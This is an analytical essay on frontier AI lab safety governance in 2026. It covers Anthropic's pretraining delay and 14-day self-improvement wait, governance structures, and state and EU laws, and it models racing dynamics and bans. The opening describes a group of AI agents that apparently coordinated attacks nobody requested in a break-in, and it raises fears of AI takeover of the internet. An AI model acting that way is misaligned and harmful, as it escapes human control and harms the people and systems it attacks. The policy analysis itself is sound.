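In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

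According to Berkowitz, the leaders of three rival labs backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

Making these statements required little sacrifice. Altman did say that the shift toward safety would require a sacrifice, which he thought worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The day before the essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that he had also told staff OpenAI might coordinate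 a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI had launched Astra about a week earlier.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The one step he took alone was to give outside evaluators access, which can expose careless work but doesn't slow anything down by itself. The larger steps depended on other companies and governments. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good argument for coordination, but Anthropic would give up little relative to its rivals under his main proposal.

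David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the public would know they had only wanted rules that favored them, or had been playing election-season politics. Anthropic partly met his challenge 11 weeks later.

### Anthropic's measures of November 30

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before pretraining began. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

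According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. They had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but it kept selling its existing models.

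As a fourth measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every lab.

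This time Anthropic acted without an accident forcing it to, unlike in the summer. Nolan reports that after the summer pauses, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher wrote that labs should act "proactively" next time, and Anthropic now used the same word. The staff transfers may be the biggest sacrifice, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can't work on the next product while they work on alignment.

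Rivals did not clearly follow. On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, that supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The essay also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project put the benefit much lower. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting.

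The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods make the company's computing power go 15 percent further by January than in November. A run started in January should then produce a model as strong as a November run would have produced with 15 percent more computing power. The researchers get a stronger model and lose only some weeks of using it. Lifland thinks the group's simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

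Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. He expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock ran the same group's simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, but it stays small because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

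These figures are uncertain, and they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same simulation. But they suggest a large gap between Anthropic's measures and its own goal, since in September Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "even an extra year or two".

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) tried an assumption more generous to Anthropic. If all progress stopped during each wait and humanity were six model generations from losing control, the waits would add 84 days. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait it recommends unless its competitors do too.

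But a forecast of when dangerous abilities arrive leaves out part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Six weeks of security work could make the new model harder to steal for as long as it exists, even if equally capable models arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic gets done by January. If the delay sets research back by only two or three days, Anthropic has also given up little of its technical lead, though it may still lose sales if its next product comes out six weeks late.

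### Other reasons to slow down

A company that is about to sell shares has reasons to look responsible. On June 4, Anthropic published a report that warned about self-improving AI and called on labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for its share offering only days earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay going public. (OpenAI did put off its own offering, although it had financial reasons as well.)

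Anthropic's November measures, its most costly, are harder to explain as an attempt to impress new investors, because the company had already raised $81 billion and had less need to impress them than ever. However, ABC News reported that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss.

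Defenders can point out that a race to the top is supposed to work this way, with labs doing well by being careful. But the incentive fails when a lab can look careful with less sacrifice than actual care requires. A commenter quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway.

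Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. One of them made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain from cheating would be much larger. That exception matters because the builder-first argument depends on the careful lab being most reliable in those months.

The labs may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. By September 12 the congressional elections were less than two months away, legislators wanted action, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to halt development and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

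Labs may have adopted safety measures mainly because they feared regulation. Anthropic's requests for binding laws partly answer this suspicion, though Karpf thinks the company favors rules that would give it an advantage. Even if fear of regulation was the main motive, the measures could still be good. But they would be evidence that labs respond to governments, and a lab that slows down because politicians are threatening a ban may speed up again when the politicians lose interest.

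Finally, Anthropic may have slowed down because its lead over Chinese labs allowed it to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that US labs have made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic has less reason to fear that Chinese labs will catch up, since they are falling behind and AI is speeding up research in the United States. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead authoritarian states. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, the leader likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

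Anthropic's lead over American rivals is much shorter. If it were three months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay in its next product could use up half of that lead. The commenter therefore thinks the company had reasons beyond convenience for its decision. He also defends its refusal to stop alone, arguing with rough numbers that if things would go well 80 percent of the time with Anthropic in the race and 60 percent without it, stopping would be a bad bet. Häggström rejects this kind of reasoning and holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

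### Compared with a pause commitment

A pause commitment would have required a lab to stop until the required safeguards were ready, even if that took years. OpenAI came closest to pausing with Astra, but only slowed the model's development.

In the summer, both labs went beyond what most pause commitments would have required. Such commitments depend on what a model can do, but the accidents happened because of how models behaved during training and tests. A lab that followed only its written thresholds could have continued, so the labs' judgment mattered here.

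Anthropic's November delay also went beyond its current policy, which requires a delay only when the company has a significant lead or all its close competitors can show that their models are safe. Amodei has described the labs as a few months apart, which suggests that neither condition applied. The delay resembles the old promise in one respect, because Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not good enough and will wait longer if they still fall short in January.

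A company can fit a six-week delay into its schedule, but the old promise could have required far more, perhaps the years-long pause that Karnofsky had feared.

Anthropic also decides for itself when it has met the higher standard. It made the same kind of judgment under the old policy, but it could only get out of that promise by changing a public document and defending the change. It can end a voluntary delay without doing either. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", which no lab can provide alone.

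If Anthropic's safeguards are still not ready in January and a rival has just launched a better model, a second postponement would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first.

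## Is the drift structural, or can ownership rules, law and agreements stop it?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have different legal structures, but all three have loosened their safety promises. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations; a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The structural view is that commercial pressure will eventually force any lab that wants to stay at the frontier to loosen its promises, whatever its legal form. The opposing view is that erosion depends on who leads and owns the lab and which rules bind it, so better arrangements could prevent it.

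### Two readings of the same record

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the three structures and concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". She blames the cost of training and running AI, which forces every lab to keep raising money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls the process "amoral drift" and suggests it may be inevitable. According to the note, employees also push for profit, because those paid in shares will care more about the share price than about the mission.

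Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models, rather than being fixed. He thinks a careful company can lead others to follow its example, but that example alone isn't enough. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic defines success partly as AI safety becoming a universal practice "backstopped by law".

The two sides are closer than they sound, and they disagree mainly about how much a lab can do on its own before governments pass laws. Karpf believes that every new technology "bends toward money" and doubts that labs can restrain themselves. But he also writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since governments can use regulation to change what the market rewards.

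Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models shows that a frontier lab does not have to yield every time. The refusal is still consistent with a weaker structural claim, that labs yield when a safeguard is expensive and a rival is close behind. If that is right, a remedy will work only if it removes the pressure that caused the erosion, whether it comes from investors or rivals. Labs give in more easily when they can judge their own models and when staff who would object have left.

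### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

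The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets in this balance. Directors meet their legal duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months and lost billions of dollars in sales, a stockholder who sued them for neglecting profit would probably lose. He would probably also lose if they released the model on time and he sued them for neglecting humanity.

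Only stockholders can bring such a case. Fried and Reiter explain that directors owe no duty to the public on account of the public benefit. The stockholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Before the offering, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Now about 24,000 shares are enough at the offer price of $83. Going public therefore made it much easier for a group that cares about safety to sue Anthropic's directors, but it did not make such a case easier to win.

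OpenAI's directors must disregard profit in safety and security decisions, but Anthropic's charter doesn't specify how its directors should weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's terms may not be permanent, though. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hurt OpenAI's share offering, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the terms.

Under public benefit law, a lab's leaders therefore cannot say that their duty to shareholders forced them to sell a dangerous model, but they are still free to sell it.

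### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic added two more protections, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a special share for its founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five kinds of stock that resulted.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
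| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including three of the seven directors | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |

Under these terms, ordinary investors generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote", according to the filing. The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't shrink when the company issues more stock, and it lasts until fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

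The founders lose control of a vote if most of them cannot agree on how to cast it, because their share then follows the split among the Class A votes. A serious dispute over safety might divide them, and public investors would then decide the matter.

The trust's power is less direct. Its trustees must have no financial interest in the company, and they elect their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy. If they disliked a launch, they could demand an outside review of the company's Risk Report or replace directors, but they could not forbid the launch themselves. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in the filing that makes clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

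Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped set up the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's fifth seat was empty, and so was one of the four seats it fills on Anthropic's board. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

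Others can also remove the trust's power. Writing in May 2026, before the offering, Fried and Reiter report that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement through what they call a "kill switch". Anthropic has not disclosed how large that supermajority must be. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the "amoral drift" argument is right, employees with valuable shares will side against trustees who cost them money, as OpenAI's staff sided against its board in 2023.

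Fried and Reiter defend the kill switch as protection against trustees who do too much. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it gave an independent board the power to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license under which an Israeli company sold the ice cream. Before the license ran out, Unilever enabled the Israeli company to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely. The board had hurt the owner and achieved the opposite of its aim. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers.) The comparison is loose, because a board that wrongly delays an AI model can release it later. But trustees have a reason to be timid if they know that using their power can cause them to lose it.

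### Investors and rivals

These arrangements do protect Anthropic from investors' votes, so no activist fund can threaten to replace Amodei because a model is late. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor, who says that the trust and the founders hold the real power, so everyone else can only decide whether to trust them with society's interests.

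The founders also have a personal financial interest. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which would still leave him or her with about $4 billion.

The company also needs more money than it has. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the offering at $131 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it then raised about $107 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares. The earlier cash and the new money together would cover less than a third of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, who can influence the company even without votes.

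Ownership rules do little to relieve pressure from rivals, even when founders can't be outvoted. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had no public shareholders, and the trust had existed for more than two years. Its leaders attributed the change to what competitors were doing. By Mowshowitz's reading, the October filing makes a similar argument about the future. In it, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that most steps to slow frontier AI development have to apply to the whole industry.

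Fried and Reiter draw the same conclusion for the whole industry. If only one or two companies have guardians who can put the mission above profit, the others will take the opportunities those companies give up. The guardians may also hesitate to stop a project because its engineers could take it to another company. So ownership rules can change how a lab behaves when it is well ahead, but they do much less in a close race, where Anthropic's own policy leaves it free to proceed.

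### Laws that make labs publish

A law can bind all rivals at once. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report on new models at release, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

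| | Can a lab rewrite its own framework? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, but it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

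Google DeepMind and xAI made their wording vaguer in 2025 without explanation. SB 53 now requires a company that does this to give the public its reasons. But the law already applied in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent that change. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor.

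The state fines are also small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Three percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, so the European fine could affect a launch decision.

SB 53 can reward weaker promises. A lab breaks the law if it promises a month of testing and stops after three weeks, but it can stop after three days if it promised only "appropriate" testing. The EU code is better in this respect. Its signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they agree to proceed only if they judge that a model meets them, and the European Commission can examine how they reached that judgment.

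Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, would bring any case under SB 53, and his office is already investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has gone further using powers it already had. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on possible consumer protection violations. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

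The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a lab that advertises its care and then acts carelessly may face enforcement. That gives safety promises some of the legal force they have lacked. But like SB 53, a rule against deception most constrains the companies that promise the most. The FTC could use its power over unfair practices against a careless lab that promised nothing, but only by showing that the lab's conduct harmed consumers or was likely to.

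### The law that Amodei proposes

Anthropic backed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but in June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publication requirements were no longer enough. He wants AI law to resemble the rules for aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed.

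Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, as summarized by The Decoder, labs would publish a risk report every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop labs from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, an official system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. Unlike any ownership rule, this would take the judgment about a model's danger away from the lab that profits from it.

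The June proposal mainly concerns a model's release, so a lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. In November, Amodei added speed limits on AI that improves itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted on its own. The difference is a fair measure of how much competition limits what a lab will do without a law. Even the legal wait would cause a delay of only months, since a 60-day wait led to a 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's simulation.

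A lab that asks for regulation may also shape it to suit itself. In its framework, Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strict. But a draft bill leaked from the company would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Until Congress passes a law, the proposal shows what Anthropic says it wants but puts no pressure on its rivals.

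### Promises that depend on each other

Labs could also bind each other without waiting for Congress. One way is a matching promise, in which a lab agrees to take a precaution if its rivals do. Askell and colleagues' condition for cooperation shows why this might help. In the earlier example, a lab valued mutual care at 4, being careful alone at 0, being careless alone at 3 and mutual carelessness at 2. It needed to believe that its rival was more than two thirds likely to be careful, because it might end up being careful alone. A matching promise removes that outcome. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, the lab now compares

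4p + 2(1 − p) with 3p + 2(1 − p)

and does better by matching whenever p is above zero.

This works only if the lab can tell in time whether its rival is keeping its side of the agreement, and if it would rather both labs be careful than exploit a careful rival. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could help with the first condition. Anthropic now has some, and similar access at every lab would let each one check the others without seeing their secrets.

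Anthropic's promise to match its competitors is also less likely to take effect the more competitors there are, because it applies only if every one with a comparable model can make a strong argument for safety. If there were four such competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of qualifying, the chance that all four would qualify would be only 41 percent. A promise that allowed one holdout would take effect more often, but it would leave that holdout free to race.

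The agreements labs have reached are much looser. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, funds safety research and shares some information about risks. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for the industry. Felstead argues that common standards make labs easier to compare and audit. But if the labs write the standards themselves, they will be tempted to choose ones they already meet.

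Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the White House accord of September, the agreement contains little that would slow a lab down.

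Competition law makes stronger agreements risky. If three labs agree to hold back their next models for two months, they may be protecting the public, but they are also competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell. Felstead writes that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs, even if they would win it. Until 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC had joint guidelines that recognized that consumers may benefit when competitors collaborate. That year Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests that Congress could create explicit protections, modeled on those it already gives joint research.

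A law that slowed every lab would avoid the problem, because the labs would not have to agree. Agreements are therefore most useful where no single law covers every lab, especially between American and Chinese labs. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but it would not limit how fast labs develop AI.

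### Liability and insurance

Courts can make labs pay for the harm they cause, but bankruptcy limits what a lab can lose in a catastrophe. Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance. He favors a single specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the labs, that would cover only catastrophes. It would base each lab's premium on the lab's risk, inspect the lab's precautions and refuse to cover reckless projects.

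A shared insurer could relieve competitive pressure in a way that ordinary liability does not. If one lab skipped a costly test, its premium would rise, so it would gain less by undercutting a careful competitor. The other labs would also want the insurer to be strict, since they would share the cost of a disaster. Trout doubts that such an insurer would arise without a legal mandate, and he warns that a broad mandate covering routine claims would do less good. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper.

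Nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to price the risk accurately, and insurance weakens a company's incentive to be careful unless the insurer checks closely. No insurer could pay the claim if humans lost control of AI. Insurers could still help prevent that by imposing safety rules in advance, but the benefit would come from the rules, which a regulator could also impose.

### Which pressures remain

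| Remedy | Status | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder and trustee control | In force at Anthropic | Investors' votes | Need for capital, rivals |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code | In force, except RAISE | Some of the freedom to change rules or hide problems | Rivals' speed, labs writing their own rules |
| Amodei's proposed law | Proposed | Domestic rivals, labs judging themselves | Foreign rivals |
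| Agreements between labs | Weak and voluntary | Very little so far | Nearly all |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Proposed | Some of the gain from cutting corners | Foreign rivals, harms too large to insure |

The remedies in force work best against investor pressure and secrecy, but the promises that eroded most were those that could have let a rival pull ahead. None of these remedies makes a lab wait when its competitors will not. The European rules come closest, since they carry large fines and labs are expected not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, but each lab decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

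No remedy has much effect on who stays at a lab, either. Laws can protect an employee who reports a danger, but they cannot stop those most worried about it from leaving or make a company replace them with people who would object as strongly.

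## If responsible labs drift, does the case for letting them build first fail?

The erosion of a responsible lab's safety commitments can refute the claim that the lab will build superintelligence at an acceptable risk. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the lab is a better builder than whoever would replace it. But that second claim matters only if someone will build superintelligence whatever governments do, and a ban is an attempt to stop anyone from building it.

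### What erosion does to each reading

In the hypothetical example at the start, a careful lab runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, its replacement would run a 20 percent risk, and society should accept at most 2 percent. On the absolute reading, drift matters only if it pushes the lab's risk over that limit. A lab whose risk rises from 1 to 1.8 percent may have broken several promises and still be safe enough. If its risk reaches 10 percent, nobody who accepts the limit can recommend letting it build.

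Weakened promises don't show whether a lab's risk is above or below the limit. Risk also depends on the state of safety research and how powerful the models are, so it can fall after a lab drops a promise or rise while the lab keeps every one. But as GovAI points out, Anthropic's current policy would let the company publish a Risk Report in which it finds the risk unacceptably high and still justifies releasing the model. Its only defense would then be how it compares with other labs.

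Some critics reject the absolute reading whether or not labs weaken their safety commitments. Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", while Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero. Bengio's standard therefore rules out even a lab that never weakened a commitment. Taken literally, it would also rule out building superintelligence after decades of successful safety research.

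On the comparative reading, a lab that has gone from 1 to 10 percent is still better than a replacement at 20. The premise fails only if drift closes the gap, or if the gap was never as wide as people thought. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives a reason to suspect it was narrower. Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic had not had an accident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but he thinks that was partly luck. If he is right, the gap between the labs is smaller than their accident records suggest.

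### The replacement argument

Defenders reply that if Anthropic stopped, its customers, researchers and investors would go to labs that take less care. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon described this belief among Anthropic's staff. On this view, drift is regrettable but isn't a reason to stop, because a lab that has kept half its safeguards is still better than a replacement that never had them.

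In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applied the same reasoning to pausing. It argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Lawfare agreed that a single lab would accomplish little by pausing.

GovAI's researchers accept much of Anthropic's reasoning but see more value in a pause. They write that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and could have led others to act. People tend to believe a warning when the person giving it gives up a lot to do so. A pause might therefore help bring about the deliberation that Anthropic finds missing, though no lab has paused long enough to test this.

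Defenders also point to what a frontier lab contributes beyond its own models. Amodei mentions the race to the top and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. The influence on law is easier to document. According to GovAI, safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the new laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Even a hostile essay from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, gives Anthropic's work some credit. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* traces Washington's turn toward scrutiny to Mythos, the hacking model that Anthropic withheld from general sale. A lab two years behind the frontier would not have had such a model to warn anyone about.

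This influence can also weaken other companies' safety commitments. GovAI worries that they will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own promises without adding the new reports that came with it. If the most trusted lab loosens its rules and its rivals follow, the whole industry becomes more dangerous, but the lab still looks as good next to its rivals as it did before.

### Does a careful lab speed up the race?

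Since Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing other labs into two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety. That might be a good trade if the safety standards were high enough, but he considers Anthropic's "still woefully inadequate".

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much an extra lab increases the risk. Two racing labs take about 28 months to get through the most dangerous period of development, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Adding a third, identical lab shortens the period to 18 months and raises the chance to 75 percent, because each lab has more rivals to beat.

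Suppose the third lab raced as fast as the others but added no danger of its own. By Gan's figures, the other two labs would still create a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 53 percent if the third had stayed out. So a lab that is harmless itself can increase the danger by making its rivals hurry. If the third lab is as dangerous as the others, it can offset its entry only by getting all three to spend about a quarter of their computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent.

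These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The model also omits the benefit that defenders value most, a lab's ability to bring about a law. If a law held all three labs to the pace that was best for them jointly, the risk would fall to 6 percent. Suppose such a law could not pass without the third lab. By the same figures, its entry would be justified if it gave the law about a one-in-three chance of passing.

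Even if entering the race was a mistake, it doesn't follow that the lab should now leave. Gan's model suggests that one lab's restraint would still help. If one of its three labs almost stopped its research, the others would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is a bigger benefit than Anthropic's remark about front-runners implies. But the labs in the model are all equally careful, and Anthropic's defenders deny that real labs are. Rivals might also speed up instead, depending on how much winning is worth.

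Research gives some support to putting the careful lab in front. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), one possible pattern has the leader race to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers also tended to play more safely when they were ahead. But the same findings suggest that careless labs will take more risks when they are behind a careful leader, and the leader's pause ends if one of them catches up.

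### Safer than rivals, with no floor

Requiring a lab to be safer than its rivals sets no fixed limit on how dangerous it may become. If the risk from the lab that would replace it rises from 20 to 40 percent, the careful lab's own risk can rise from 10 to 30 percent and it will still meet that standard.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and is willing to call him the "less-bad-AI-guy". But he expects commercial pressure to warp Amodei's good intentions, and thinks Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. His main point is that being the least bad builder does not qualify someone to decide how fast the industry should go.

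If each lab claims that only it will behave morally, as Bengio reports, at most one of them can be right.

Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because otherwise the race to the top would not justify the race to superintelligence. A defender of letting responsible labs build first who gives up that belief has to fall back on the claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway.

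### What a ban would change

If a ban held, no other lab would replace the careful one, so there would be nothing to compare it with. We would then need to ask how likely a ban must be to hold for it to be the better choice.

Let c be the risk if governments allow building and r the risk if they ban it and the ban fails. Let q be the chance that the ban holds, and suppose that there is no risk while it does. The ban is then safer if

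r(1 − q) < c, so q > 1 − c/r

The table gives the chance of success that a ban would need if r is 20 percent. Without a ban, anyone may build, so the careful lab might not be first. The right-hand column accounts for this by assuming that the careful lab and its more dangerous rival each have an even chance of being first.

| Careful lab's risk | Careful lab certain to build first | Careful lab has an even chance |
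|---|---|---|
| 1% (before drift) | 95% | 48% |
| 10% (after drift) | 50% | 25% |

Drift therefore weakens the case for letting responsible labs build first but does not refute it. A careful lab remains better than the lab that would replace it, but a ban can now be much less reliable and still be the better option. To reject a ban, critics now have to argue that it would probably fail, not just that its enforcement would be less than nearly certain.

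The calculation leaves out the benefits of superintelligence, which Amodei considers great. A ban that governments could lift would delay those benefits but not necessarily prevent them. A failed ban might also let someone worse, such as a secret military program, build superintelligence. If r were 40 percent, a ban would need a 75 percent chance of success to match a drifted lab that was certain to be first. But a ban that failed after ten years would still have given safety researchers ten more years to work.

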